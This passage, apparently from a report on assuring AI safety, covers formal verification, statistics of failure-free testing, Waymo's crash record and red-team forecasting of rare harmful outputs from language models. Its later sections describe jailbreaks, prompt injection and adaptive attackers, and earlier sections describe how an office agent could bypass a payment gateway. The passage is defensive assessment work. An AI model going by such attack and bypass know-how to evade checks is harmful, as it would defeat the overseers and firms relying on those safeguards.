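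*Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) covers the largest systems. Its method applies to monotone systems, in which raising any of the numbers that describe the current state never lowers any number in the next state. In a monotone traffic model, for example, adding cars to one stretch of road never reduces the number of cars on any stretch a moment later. The method also requires that danger lie in one direction, such as too many cars.

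Checking takes much less computation under these conditions. Alavi and colleagues divide the possible states into boxes. Within each box, the highest corner leads to the worst next state, so they need not sample the interior. The number of simulator queries can then grow in proportion to the number of state variables, rather than exponentially. They verified a 13,659-variable network of oscillators, based on a power grid, with 13,666 queries in about 13 minutes. A traffic network with 1,000 variables required 151,001 queries and a form of k-induction with k = 50,000. On a model of interacting populations, two rival methods succeeded with two variables but not with three.

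The jump from three variables to 13,659 is therefore partly due to a change in the problem being solved. Alavi and colleagues point out that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one, which would let the method cover more systems, but the guarantees proved for the larger system may be too loose to be useful for the original. Their proofs also depend on the accuracy of the simulator that answers the queries.

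*Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) addresses the difficulty of scale by giving up the guarantee over unlimited steps. A monitor checks the certificate while the system runs, and only for states that the system could reach soon. This needs far less computation than checking every state in advance, and it can reveal that a certificate is wrong. The guarantee covers only a short period ahead, which moves forward as the system runs.

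### Proving facts about the gateway instead of the model

Sirman and colleagues report that their solver can handle networks with up to 68 million nodes, but size is not the only obstacle to verifying a language-model agent. The office agent has no short list of state variables, and its next state depends on what people write in their emails, which nobody has an equation for. It is also hard to define "unsafe" for a paragraph of text.

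The payment gateway avoids all of this because the firm proves a fact about the program that carries out the agent's actions and leaves the model unverified. Shen and colleagues list several systems, including AgentSpec and ShieldAgent, that check an agent's actions against rules while it works. They note that such systems generally assume someone has already supplied the relevant rule. Their own checker, STAR-Guard, uses a language model to recover rules from earlier conversation, so its guarantee holds only if that model finds the right rule.

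The approach works better for some of the office agent's three serious failures than for others. For payments, the gateway can require a record of approval from a person the agent cannot impersonate. To protect records, the firm can replace the delete command with one that moves files to an archive the agent cannot empty. In both cases, an ordinary program can check the facts that the rule depends on.

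Confidential material is harder because a program can block messages that contain files labelled "confidential" but cannot recognise the same information once the agent has reworded it. The firm could forbid all outside email for the rest of any session in which the agent has opened a confidential file. This rule is easy to enforce and could support a proof if nothing carries the information into a later session, but it would stop the agent from doing much of its job.

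Sirman and colleagues' proof covers one set of weights, so the solver has to be run again whenever the network is retrained. But because the gateway's proof assumes nothing about the model, it holds after every model update, provided that the agent still has no other way to spend money.

### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) describes an ambitious family of approaches for extending proof to advanced AI. Each approach has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of harm, that others can check.

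Dalrymple and colleagues begin their argument for the plan with critical infrastructure, which must meet high safety standards. They expect that some AI systems will soon be at least as safety-critical, and conclude that these systems should meet standards at least as strict. They also conclude that, above some threshold of risk or capability, the developer should have to supply the evidence that a system meets them.

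The main attempt to put this into practice is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) that Dalrymple initially led. In *Safeguarded AI*, the second version of the programme's thesis, Ammann writes that the original plan was to demonstrate economic benefits from frontier AI in business and safety-critical settings. The programme's Technical Area 2 was to fund a dedicated team to develop the machine learning for this.

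ARIA cancelled that part in late 2025. Dalrymple explained in an interview with ARIA (2025) that the programme would probably have selected no team. Frontier models were improving so quickly that many of the abilities the team would have developed seemed likely to arrive anyway. ARIA moved its effort to Technical Area 1, which develops the tools for writing models and specifications and for checking proofs. It has since begun shifting towards applications, probably starting with cybersecurity and microelectronics.

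The change of plan is not evidence that the approach failed, but the programme has not shown that it works for a general-purpose agent. Dalrymple's explanation does help with the common objection that formal proofs take too much expert labour. If AI systems can write the proofs and a small trusted program can check them, labour matters much less.

Other objections concern the world model and the specification, and easier proofs do less to answer them. Critics argue that formal verification works well for software and hardware because engineers can write down exactly what a program or chip should do, but that nobody can do the same for an AI system's effects on people. A label such as "provably safe" could therefore create false confidence. Some critics also worry that applying formal verification to unsuitable problems will set back the areas where it does work.

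Supporters can reply that a model does not have to be exact. If it includes everything that could happen, along with some things that could not, a proof that covers all of it still holds. But if the model has to include everything people might do in response to an email, the agent may have no provably safe action. A more modest suggestion is to claim only that safety is provable under certain assumptions, and to state them openly.

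ARIA's choice of cybersecurity and microelectronics fits the modest version. Proofs in these fields are about code or circuit designs, which already have precise descriptions. Success would be valuable, since insecure software is one of the ways an AI system could cause harm, but the proofs would still not cover most of what the office agent does.

### Correct proofs about the wrong thing

In *Logic and Epistemology*, Rushby lists questions that lie outside a formal proof about a program, including whether the specification is correct and complete, whether the real system behaves like its formal description once the compiler, operating system and hardware are involved, and whether the assumptions describe the environment adequately. A proof checker cannot answer any of these, because it checks only the formal description.

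The vancomycin controller, for example, relies on a world model that may be wrong. The model treats the body as a single volume of fluid, although Sirman and colleagues acknowledge that more accurate models exist. It also assumes that the patient swallows the drug, but hospitals normally give vancomycin for severe infections through a drip because the gut absorbs very little of it. And the paper defines the total concentration in its theorem to include only drug from the controller's doses, not any already in the blood when treatment starts. These gaps look repairable, and the study was meant to demonstrate a method, but the proof checker would accept the induction even if nobody repaired them.

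A rule can leave out a harm. In the same study, Sirman and colleagues mention that too low a dose risks treatment failure, but the property they prove concerns only overdoses. A controller that gave every patient almost none of the drug would satisfy it. Similarly, the payment gateway prevents the agent from spending $10,001 but would let it send $9,000 to a fraudster.

Harm can also come from a combination of steps that are each allowed. Suppose the office agent may copy any document into a project folder and may share project folders with outside partners. It could then copy a confidential document into a folder and share that folder with an outsider, even though neither rule alone allows it to send confidential documents outside. To prevent this, the checker has to track what each folder contains, and the invariant has to cover the folder's contents and its readers together. Each new tool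 adds combinations that someone must think of.

Losses can also add up across agents. If each of the 1,000 employees has an agent with its own $10,000 limit, the firm can lose $10 million even if every gateway works perfectly. A limit on the firm's total spending needs one shared record and a proof that the record stays correct when many agents use it at once.

Finally, the agent's surroundings can change after the proof is complete. An employee might save a company card in the agent's browser so that it can book trains. The gateway still enforces its limit on every purchase it receives, but the agent can now make purchases that bypass it. The theorem remains true, but it no longer guarantees a limit on the agent's spending.

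### How much to trust a proof

Because of these problems, a proved claim has some chance of being false in practice. The proof itself may also contain a mistake. For example, a refereed 2007 paper presented a security proof for XCB-AES, a disk encryption method, and the analysis later turned out to be badly wrong. Machine checking greatly reduces such mistakes but does not eliminate them. In the vancomycin study, Rocq accepts the solver's result without checking it, so a bug in the solver could invalidate the proof.

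Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, shows how much even moderate doubt matters. Suppose that 90% of newly certified airliner models have a chance of accident of at most 10^−7 per flight, as their safety analysis claims, but the other 10% are much worse, at 10^−2. For someone who boards a new model and knows nothing else about it, the bound on the risk is

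0.9 × 10^−7 + 0.1 × 10^−2 ≈ 10^−3.

That is about 10,000 times the claimed figure, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. Even if the analysis proved a risk of exactly zero, the bound would still be about 10^−3, but reducing the doubt from 10% to 1% would lower it to about 10^−4. Once a claim is this strong, work on the proof's assumptions can lower the bound far more than a stronger conclusion can.

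The percentages are illustrative, and nobody has good figures for how often proofs about AI systems turn out to be wrong. In *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024) cite the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as cases from older industries in which careful safety assessments were badly mistaken. For AI, *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) recommends attaching a probability to a safety case's main claim, partly so developers can see which doubts matter most.

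The risk if the proof is wrong matters as much as the chance that it is wrong. In their conference slides, Bishop and colleagues consider a proved risk of 10^−6 with 90% confidence and no limit on the risk if the proof is wrong, which gives a bound of about 0.1. Strigini recommends backup claims, which still hold if the main one fails. If separate evidence showed that the airliner's risk was at most 10^−4 even when the main analysis was wrong, the bound would fall from about 10^−3 to about 10^−5.

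A firm can build a backup of this kind into its system. If the payment gateway draws on a prepaid account that holds $15,000, a mistake in the gateway's proof can cost the firm at most $5,000 more than it planned. The bank won't pay out more than the account holds, whatever the gateway's code does. A second check inside the same gateway would give less protection, because one programming error could defeat both checks.

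Over repeated use, doubt about a proof affects the total risk in the same way as a possible flaw in a system. In Strigini's example, the chance of at least one accident stays near 10% over thousands of flights. A proof that is 90% likely to be right is therefore still very valuable over a long horizon, provided the conditions that made it right do not change.

Safe operation can also reduce the doubt. Bishop and colleagues give an example in which assessors are 80% confident that the risk is at most 10^−5 per use. After 1,000 uses without an accident, the most cautious estimate of the risk at the next use falls to 10^−4. The estimate keeps falling towards 10^−5 as the record grows, but never reaches it.

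## What failure-free testing and operation can show

The office agent completed 500 test episodes without a serious failure. If its true failure rate were p per episode, the chance of seeing no serious failures would be (1 − p)^500. That chance drops to 5% when p is about 0.6%, so the firm can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.6%. The rule of three gives nearly the same answer by dividing 3 by n, the number of clean episodes. It works because (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−np), which is 5% when np is about 3.

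The 95% measures how demanding the test was. An agent with a failure rate above 0.6% would have passed less than one time in twenty. But an agent with a rate of 0.6% could have passed by luck, and it would have a more than 99% chance of failing at least once in another 1,000 episodes, which is how many the firm's employees will run on the first day.

The firm's target for the year requires a failure rate of about 1 in 25 million episodes. By the rule of three, showing that the agent meets this target would take 75 million episodes without a failure, as many as the firm's 1,000 employees would run in 300 years.

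### Failures too rare to test for

Aviation engineers faced this problem decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a flight computer with a failure probability of only 10^−9 over a ten-hour mission. If it fails at a constant rate, its average time to failure is about 10^10 hours. Testers would have to run one computer for about 1.14 million years, or 10,000 computers for 114 years, to see one failure on average. A good estimate of the failure rate would require more failures and therefore even longer testing. If the rate changed during the mission, testers would also need separate results for each part of it.

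A target of 10^−9 failures per hour is less extreme than it looks. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculated in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that this rate would leave about a 10% chance of at least one failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

They reached a similar conclusion about testing with a Bayesian method, which starts with a probability for each possible failure rate and updates it as evidence comes in. For an observer who begins with no opinion about the rate, a system that has run for a time t₀ without failure has a chance of t₀/(t₀ + t) of running for a further time t without failure. An even chance of a billion more hours without failure therefore requires a billion failure-free hours first. By the same formula, the office agent has a one in three chance of getting through another 1,000 episodes without failure and a 0.2% chance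 of getting through the year. The one in three figure is less pessimistic than the one from the rule of three because it averages over all possible failure rates, instead of using the highest rate that the test doesn't rule out.

Cars have a less demanding target, but it is still hard to reach by driving. *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, uses the American average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. If the cars did kill people at the human rate, measuring that rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries and minor crashes are much more common, so a few million miles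 without one would be enough for those. A fleet's record can therefore be strong evidence about injuries even when it is very weak evidence about deaths.

Fixing the faults found in testing can make a system more reliable, but with diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini looked at test data from a command-and-control system whose developers fixed faults as they appeared. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The faults that cause frequent failures show up first, leaving those that rarely cause failures. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and the only direct way to rule that out is another long run without failures.

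Faster computers have since made much longer tests possible. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) argued that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the test environment is accurate and whether the program that judges the results can be trusted. They also denied ever having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, since the limit depends on the system and on how much testing someone can afford. The firm could run millions of simulated office episodes in parallel. But if the simulated mailbox never contains the kind of message that confuses the agent, or the grading program misses a leak because the agent reworded the document, episodes without a recorded failure would be weak evidence that the agent is safe.

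### Starting with a chance that the system is flawless

Littlewood and Strigini concluded that strong assurance after a feasible amount of testing requires strong reasons for confidence beforehand. In *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) worked out the consequences of one such reason, the "probability of fault-freeness", which is the probability that the system has no fault capable of causing the failure in question. If it is 90%, the system has at least a 90% chance of getting through any amount of operation without that failure, as in the earlier example of a possible flaw.

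Clean episodes raise that figure, but how much depends on how often a flawed system would fail, which nobody knows. Strigini and Povyakalo's solution is conservative Bayesian inference, which uses whatever failure rate gives the most pessimistic forecast. That rate is neither very high nor very low, because a flaw that causes frequent failures would probably have shown up in the test, and one that almost never causes a failure would probably stay hidden in future too. They proved that spreading the probability over several failure rates can't make the forecast worse than putting it all on the worst single rate.

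Suppose the firm is 90% sure that its office agent is flawless and wants a forecast for the next 2,500 episodes, five times as many as it has tested.

1. The worst failure rate for a flawed agent turns out to be about 1 in 1,350 per episode.
2. A flawed agent would get through the 500 test episodes with a probability of 69%, and a flawless one would do so for certain. The overall chance of a clean test is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.69, or 0.969.
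3. After a clean test, the probability that the agent is flawed falls from 10% to 0.069/0.969, or 7.1%.
4. A flawed agent would have an 84% chance of failing at least once in the next 2,500 episodes.
5. The chance of a failure is therefore 7.1% × 84%, or about 6%, which leaves a 94% chance of no failure.

If the agent really has a 90% chance of being flawless, 94% is the lowest forecast that any assumption about flawed agents could produce. Only the ratio of future to past operation matters, so 5,000 failure-free episodes would support the same forecast for the next 25,000.

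An assumption can seem cautious and still make the forecast too optimistic. Suppose the firm assumed that a flawed agent was equally likely to have any failure rate from 0 to 100%. A flawed agent would then fail in half its episodes on average, which seems pessimistic. But 500 clean episodes would almost rule out such an unreliable agent, so the forecast risk for the next 2,500 would be about 0.02% instead of 6%. Strigini and Povyakalo warn against such assumptions, and also against reusing numbers from the middle of the calculation. The 7.1% comes from the failure rate that is worst for this forecast, so it isn't a cautious estimate of the probability that the agent has a flaw.

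### From a clean record to a date

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, used this reasoning to decide how far a developer can extend the operation of a new system. The developer first chooses an acceptable risk of any mishap. The prior probability of flawlessness then determines a multiplier, k, and the confidence horizon is

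T_hor = k × T_past,

where T_past is the amount of operation so far without a mishap and T_hor is the further amount for which the risk stays acceptable. The agent's 94% forecast is the case of a 0.9 prior with k = 5. Bishop and colleagues calculated how high the prior must be for other multipliers.

| Multiplier k | Prior needed for a 95% chance of no mishap | Prior needed for a 99% chance of no mishap |
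|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

For a short extension, much of the confidence can come from the failure-free record. Someone who thinks a system is as likely to be flawed as not can still be 95% confident that it will run without failure for a further period one-fifth as long as its past operation. For a period a hundred times as long as the past operation, the prior probability that the system is flawless has to be about as high as the confidence that the developer wants at the end. The office agent's year is 500 times as long as its test, so the worst-case probability of a failure-free year is barely above the 90% chance of flawlessness that the firm assumed at the start.

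The horizon is an amount of operation, so its length in calendar time depends on how heavily people use the system. With constant use and k = 5, one year without failures covers the next five. If a factory instead adds cars to a fleet at a steady rate, the total distance driven grows with the square of the time since production began. For that total to reach k + 1 times its past value, the elapsed time must grow by a factor of √(k + 1), so the horizon is √(k + 1) − 1 times the time already elapsed. For k = 5 this is 1.45 times, so one year without failures covers about another year and a half. The rate of production makes no difference as long as it stays constant, but if the factory doubles its output after five years, the horizon falls at once from 7.2 years to 5.8.

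Software can spread much faster than cars. The agent's 2,500 episodes would last the firm's 1,000 employees until the middle of the third day. If a developer released the same agent to a million people who each ran one episode a day, the 2,500 episodes would last less than four minutes. Steady exponential growth is also worse than linear growth, because the horizon never gets longer. If use doubles every month, the total reaches six times its past value in about 2.6 months, whether the agent has been running for one year or five.

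A slower release helps because clean use extends the horizon. Suppose the firm always wants a horizon of at least ten working days. It could start with 250 employees, who would use up the 2,500 episodes in ten working days. If nothing went wrong, the record would then stand at 3,000 clean episodes and the horizon at 15,000, enough for all 1,000 employees for 15 working days. After about 48 clean working days in total, the horizon would reach the end of the year. Each extension adds risk, but if the 90% prior is right, the total risk cannot exceed 10%.

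Bishop and colleagues give a similar example with vehicles for a restricted site such as a mine. If production starts at ten a month after two years with five vehicles, the horizon falls to 10 months. If they make three a month for the first year and then ten, it never falls below 15.4 months.

### Conditions behind the horizon

The calculation assumes that the system's chance of failure at each use stays the same, which is only certain if neither the system nor its use changes. Bishop and colleagues think this assumption is realistic for a vehicle with one well-understood job in a factory or mine. For cars that developers upgrade often, it holds only for the short periods between upgrades. The office agent will have several updates in its first year. Each update resets T_past to zero unless the firm has good evidence that the old record applies to the new version.

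Past use must also resemble future use. Bishop and colleagues warn against using a summer's driving to predict a winter's, and point out that a single test car can't sample all the regions where a fleet will operate. None of the office agent's 500 test episodes included a hostile email, so for failures caused by hostile emails, its T_past is zero and its horizon is zero for any value of k.

The method treats each use as an independent trial. Bishop and colleagues consider this a tolerable approximation for rare accidents on separate car journeys. It is harder to justify for many copies of one agent. A fraudster might send the same message to all 1,000 employees of a firm, and all their agents could fall for it. If every agent ignored it, the firm's log would show 1,000 uses without a failure, but the firm would have learned only how the agent handles one message.

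A single mishap ends the argument, since a system that has failed can't be flawless. Strigini and Povyakalo consider this realistic, because engineers do withdraw a product after a failure, find and repair the fault, and start again with what is in effect a new product. A mishap is harder to interpret when rare failures are acceptable. If the acceptable rate is 1 in 10 million uses, a system that just meets it has about a 10% chance of a mishap in the first million uses and a 50% chance in the first seven million. A mishap at that stage could be due to bad luck or a bad system, and Bishop and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish the two. Once there have been dozens of failures, engineers can estimate the rate with ordinary statistics.

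A failure-free record also depends on someone noticing failures. An unapproved payment should turn up in the accounts, but if the agent sent a confidential file to an outsider who kept quiet about it, the record would still look clean. A count of clean episodes also leaves out how close the agent came to failing, information that some forecasts from red-teaming use.

The hardest condition for a language model to meet is a substantial chance of being flawless. Bishop and colleagues find such a chance plausible for simple safety monitors, such as a device that brakes when a fixed obstacle approaches too fast, but generally not for complex control functions that rely on machine learning. A language-model agent accepts any text as input and usually picks its words partly at random, so it is hard to argue that its chance of a serious failure is exactly zero. The payment gateway is a far better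 candidate, and the firm could reasonably apply the method to the gateway's spending limit but not to the agent behind it.

Even for simple software, someone has to justify the prior probability that it is fault-free. Strigini and Povyakalo suggest using either a series of similar products from the same process that proved fault-free, or data on what share of faults the verification usually catches. Littlewood and Strigini's formula for the first kind of evidence supports only modest confidence. For someone who starts with no opinion about the process, n successes in n attempts give the next product a (n + 1)/(n + 2) chance of success, so a 90% prior requires eight flawless products in a row. Nobody can directly observe that a product is flawless, only that it has not failed so far.

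### Systems that are only nearly flawless

For complex systems, Bishop and colleagues offer an alternative in which the developer needs a probability that the failure rate is below some very small number, q, rather than a probability that it is zero. As long as q times the number of uses is tiny, the difference from a flawless system is negligible, and the same multipliers apply.

Their example is a self-driving car for public roads. Before any road testing, the developer is 80% confident that the car will have no more than one accident in 100 million kilometres, and wants a 90% chance of no accident during the tests. These figures give a multiplier of 3. One car drives for a month, then three cars the next month and nine the month after. If there are no accidents, the developer then has 13 vehicle-months of driving behind it and a horizon of 39 more, which nine cars would use up in 4.3 months.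 At 10,000 kilometres per car per month, the approximation holds for the first 100 vehicle-months. By then, the accident rate that the developer treated as negligible would contribute a risk of about 1%.

The approximation fails sooner with heavier use. If the firm were 90% confident that its agent failed in fewer than 1 in a million episodes, that rate would add only 0.25% to the risk over 2,500 episodes, but 22% over the year's 250,000. To keep the added risk below 1% for the year, the firm would again need a failure rate of 1 in 25 million, and it would now need prior confidence in that rate.

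Operation without failures can't remove this limit, because the forecast treats even a good system as if it failed at exactly the rate q. If q is 1 in 1,000, the forecast would still use that rate after a billion uses without a mishap, a result Bishop and colleagues call neither useful nor credible. The developer has to lower q with other evidence, such as extensive simulation or proofs of particular safety properties. Bishop and colleagues leave open how well this would work as the system is used more. The alternative is therefore best suited to the first weeks or months of a cautious release.

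### Waymo's 271 million miles

When Kalra and Paddock wrote their report, Google's self-driving fleet, which later became Waymo's, had driven about 1.3 million miles. Waymo reports that by the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area.

That is almost exactly the distance in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, which called for 275 million miles without a death. Waymo, however, counts fatal crashes together with those that cause serious injury. Its figures work out to about 3 such crashes, compared with about 58 for human drivers over the same distance. This is strong evidence about the combined category, but it does not give a separate death rate. At the national average, human driving over that distance would lead to only about three deaths, so even a record with no deaths would barely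 show that the cars were no worse than average.

For injuries of any severity, the record is long enough for ordinary statistics. Waymo's cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, regardless of fault, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82%. The human figure is adjusted for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74%.

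An outside study found a smaller benefit and more variation between cities. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers across four markets, even though they had a higher rate in Austin. Waymo's own figures to June 2026 show 84% fewer injury crashes in Austin. The two analyses count different crashes over different periods, so both can be right.

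Waymo's human benchmarks exclude freeways, and on November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the company's driverless cars from them. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that three cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, and that a separate incident on Highway 280 involved highway patrol vehicles. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes a video of a Waymo car trying to pass a police traffic break. The DMV called the repeated entries into construction zones "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets too, but continued service on ordinary streets.

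The suspension is consistent with the crash record. The record supports the claim that Waymo's cars, running the software versions in use up to June 2026, had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers on surface streets in five areas. It can't support the same claim about freeways, because the comparison contains no human freeway driving. It would also omit this kind of failure on any road, because a car that drives through a work zone without hurting anyone isn't counted as an injury crash.

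Similar incidents had happened on May 18, and the DMV noted that the problem persisted despite an earlier restriction and Waymo's corrective steps. Bishop and colleagues had warned that repairing a machine-learning system may not lower its failure rate. Under their method, the May incidents would have ended any record of freeway driving without construction-zone incursions, and the repaired cars would have started a new record from zero miles.

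## Red-team results and the number of attempts behind them

Waymo's record comes from ordinary traffic, where hardly anyone is trying to make the cars crash. Red-teamers deliberately try to make a system fail, so a few weeks of their work can uncover weaknesses that might take years to show up in normal use. With language models, they mostly look for jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to give help its developer trained it to refuse. The firm with the office agent also has to worry about prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email.

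Every red-team result comes from a limited budget of people, hours and attempts, and the testers know only some of the possible methods. "Nobody broke the safeguards" could describe an afternoon's work by two students or a year's work by fifty specialists. How long such a result holds is therefore most naturally measured in attempts. To convert that number into months, a developer has to guess how many people will attack the system, how skilled they will be and how often they will try.

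OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a jailbreak test that allows n attempts and counts the model as passing only if all n fail. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, the earlier formula for surviving n opportunities would give the chance of passing.

In a separate test, OpenAI used an automated attacker called GPT-Red to write prompt injections, and Astra resisted 99.79% of them. Few fraudsters write messages as good as GPT-Red's, but suppose the office agent ran on Astra and each of the firm's 1,000 employees received one of that quality every week. About two would succeed each week on average, and the chance of at least one success in the first week would be 88%.

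The 88% figure also depends on every attempt having the same chance of success. The 0.21% failure rate might instead come from a few kinds of message that nearly always work. A firm would then be safe until it received one of those messages, and would soon be in trouble if it received them daily. The average success rate doesn't show this, so testers also need to know how much the risk varies between inputs and how bad the worst ones are.

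### Forecasting the worst query

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to estimate the risk from the worst inputs using a small test. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it might refuse a query 999 times and answer it the next time. Jones and colleagues call the chance of a harmful answer the query's elicitation probability. Suppose this is 1 in 1,000 for one query and 1 in a billion for another. A test that samples one answer to each would almost always record two refusals, although the first query is a million times as likely to produce a harmful answer.

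The forecast takes four steps.

1. Measure the elicitation probability, p, of every query in the test. Testers can sample many answers to each query or, more cheaply, calculate how likely the model is to give one particular harmful answer.
2. Convert each probability to a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of n, where one query in n scores at least that high. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in big samples, shows that under fairly general conditions the top end of a distribution takes one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape, for which these points fall close to a straight line.
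4. Fit a line to the ten points and extend it to the number of queries expected after release. Converting the score at that point back into a probability gives a forecast for the worst query.

Suppose a test of 1,000 queries produces a line on which one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10^−4, and one in 1,000 has at least 10^−3. On a straight line of this kind, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the size of the exponent by the same factor, here three-quarters, so it goes from 4 to 3, then to 2.25 and 1.69. The worst of 10,000 queries would have a probability of about 1 in 178, and the worst of 100,000 about 1 in 49.

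If users sent 100,000 queries of this kind and got one answer to each, the riskiest 1,000 would together have about a 40% chance of producing at least one harmful answer. Jones and colleagues call the chance of at least one harmful answer the aggregate risk and forecast it from the same line.

To check the method, they had a language model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemicals and biological agents. They made forecasts from small samples of the queries and compared those forecasts with the results from much larger samples. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, which Anthropic released in 2024, and the base models behind them.

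When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all sample sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close. The average error was a factor of about 50. If this average and the 72% cover the same forecasts, those that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been off by a factor in the thousands on average. However, most of the probabilities were tiny, and the average gap between the forecast and true probabilities was below 0.02.

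The new method's worst-query forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. A developer who treated the new method's forecast as an upper limit would still be wrong about one time in three.

Most of these results use the probability of one fixed harmful sentence as a stand-in for all harmful answers. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for telltale keywords. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst query would produce a harmful answer more than half the time. Their largest simulated release had 500,000 queries, whereas popular models receive billions a day. They expect the trend to hold at that scale, but checking it would have been too expensive.

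Developers have since tried to forecast policy violations from real use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes replaying past ChatGPT conversations and having the new model write the last reply. OpenAI forecast that about 8.6 in every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, would break its harassment policy. When OpenAI had the previous model, GPT-5.5, rewrite the last replies in its own past conversations, the estimated rates typically differed from the real ones by a factor of 1.2.

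That is far more accurate than a factor of ten, but OpenAI's problem was easier. It was estimating how often a fault occurs in ordinary conversations, where there are many examples to count, and the check did not involve a new model. OpenAI also could not fairly compare its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 with the actual results, because it had changed its method.

### Risks too rare for ordinary sampling

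Measuring each elicitation probability in Jones and colleagues' method takes a lot of compute. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found a way to do it with less. They first showed how much checking a single answer can miss. They put 313 harmful queries to five small open models, without any jailbreak, and sampled 10,000 answers to each query.

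| Model | Queries with a harmful answer when the model gave one answer | Queries with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe when each query gets one answer, but a gap of ten percentage points appears when each query gets 10,000. A comparison of two models can therefore depend on how many attempts the testers allow.

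Angell and colleagues reduced the number of samples needed by using importance sampling, a standard technique for estimating how often rare events occur. They sampled answers from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, which gives harmful answers much more often. They weighted each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to give it, compared with the unsafe version. If the unsafe version was 1,000 times as likely as the original to give an answer, each occurrence counted as one thousandth of a harmful answer.

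This method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. Angell and colleagues could estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas 500 ordinary samples would contain no harmful answer about 95% of the time. The method requires access to the model's weights, so a developer can use it on its own model but most outside testers cannot. It also relies on another language model to judge which answers are harmful.

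Rewording a query often changed its elicitation probability by several orders of magnitude. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword 309 of the queries in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. For one query to Phi-4, the probability rose from less than one in a million to 19% with the most harmful rewording. A tester who tries only one wording of each forbidden request therefore covers very little of what users might type.

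As a group, the reworded queries were still useful for forecasting, since estimates from 30% of them gave a good approximation of the worst risk among the other 70%. This is a much easier test than Jones and colleagues' hundredfold extrapolation, because the second group was only a little over twice the size of the first and came from the same pool. The study also covered only single questions to models that do not reason before answering.

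### Attackers learn from refusals

Both forecasts treat future queries as random draws from the pool that the testers sampled. This may be roughly true for ordinary users, and a developer can bring it closer to the truth by testing on queries from a trial release. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may instead adapt their queries to the model's responses, but they did not test for this.

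In the example with 100,000 queries, the worst query produces a harmful answer 1 time in 49, and someone sending queries at random would need about 100,000 attempts to find one that bad. An attacker who learned something from each refusal might need only 50. The forecast would still be correct for random queries, but it would overestimate the number of attempts this attacker needs by a factor of 2,000. An attacker might also use a method invented after the test, and the ten highest scores contain no information about such methods.

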